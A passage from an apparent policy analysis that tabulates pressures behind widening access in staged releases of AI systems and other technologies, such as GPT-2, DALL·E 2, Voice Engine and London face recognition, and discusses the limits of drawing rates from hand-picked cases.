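In the next table, "present" means there is evidence of the pressure, whether or not it caused the widening. "Absent" means the evidence suggests there was no such pressure. A substitute is something comparable that people could use without the developer's or agency's permission.

| Case | First step made the next easier | Users pressed for more | Widened after a warning sign | Substitute available | One system, several levels of access at once | More capable system under the same access |
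|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Present | Unknown | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| LLaMA and Llama 2 | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| DALL·E 2 | Present | Present | Unknown | Present | Absent | Unknown |
| Voice Engine | Present | Unknown | Absent | Present | Present | Unknown |
| Claude in Chrome | Present | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Absent | Present |
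| Claude Mythos and Fable 5 | Unknown | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| OpenAI's cyber tiers | Present | Present | Present | Unknown | Present | Present |
| London face recognition | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present |
| California robotaxis | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |

Some of these entries are debatable. Hobbyists could use the leaked copies of LLaMA as a substitute, but businesses that needed a licence could not. For London, the "users" are the police, who wanted more cameras. The police could also use more accurate software without asking anyone, whereas Waymo needed approval for its new vehicle.

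The column on substitutes fits the outside-pressure view least well. Voice Engine had rivals from the beginning, yet its release stayed small, while Anthropic released Fable 5 within nine weeks of announcing Mythos Preview, apparently before anyone else had an equal model. Substitutes clearly matter in some cases, especially DALL·E 2, but a developer can ignore them when the product would bring it more trouble than money, and can widen access before they exist when it expects them soon.

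"Present" appears seven times under warning signs. That count isn't damning by itself, because outsiders who test a new system hard will nearly always find a fault, and a developer may widen access because it has fixed it. The column doesn't show which developers fixed the fault and which came to accept it.

Counting the rows also wouldn't show whether most limited releases lead to wider ones, because the cases were chosen for contrast and because somebody had written about them. DALL·E 2 and Voice Engine, for example, are paired because one opened and the other did not. Previews that stopped early and left no record are the most likely to be missing. Estimating a rate would require listing every limited release from a given period before knowing how each ended.
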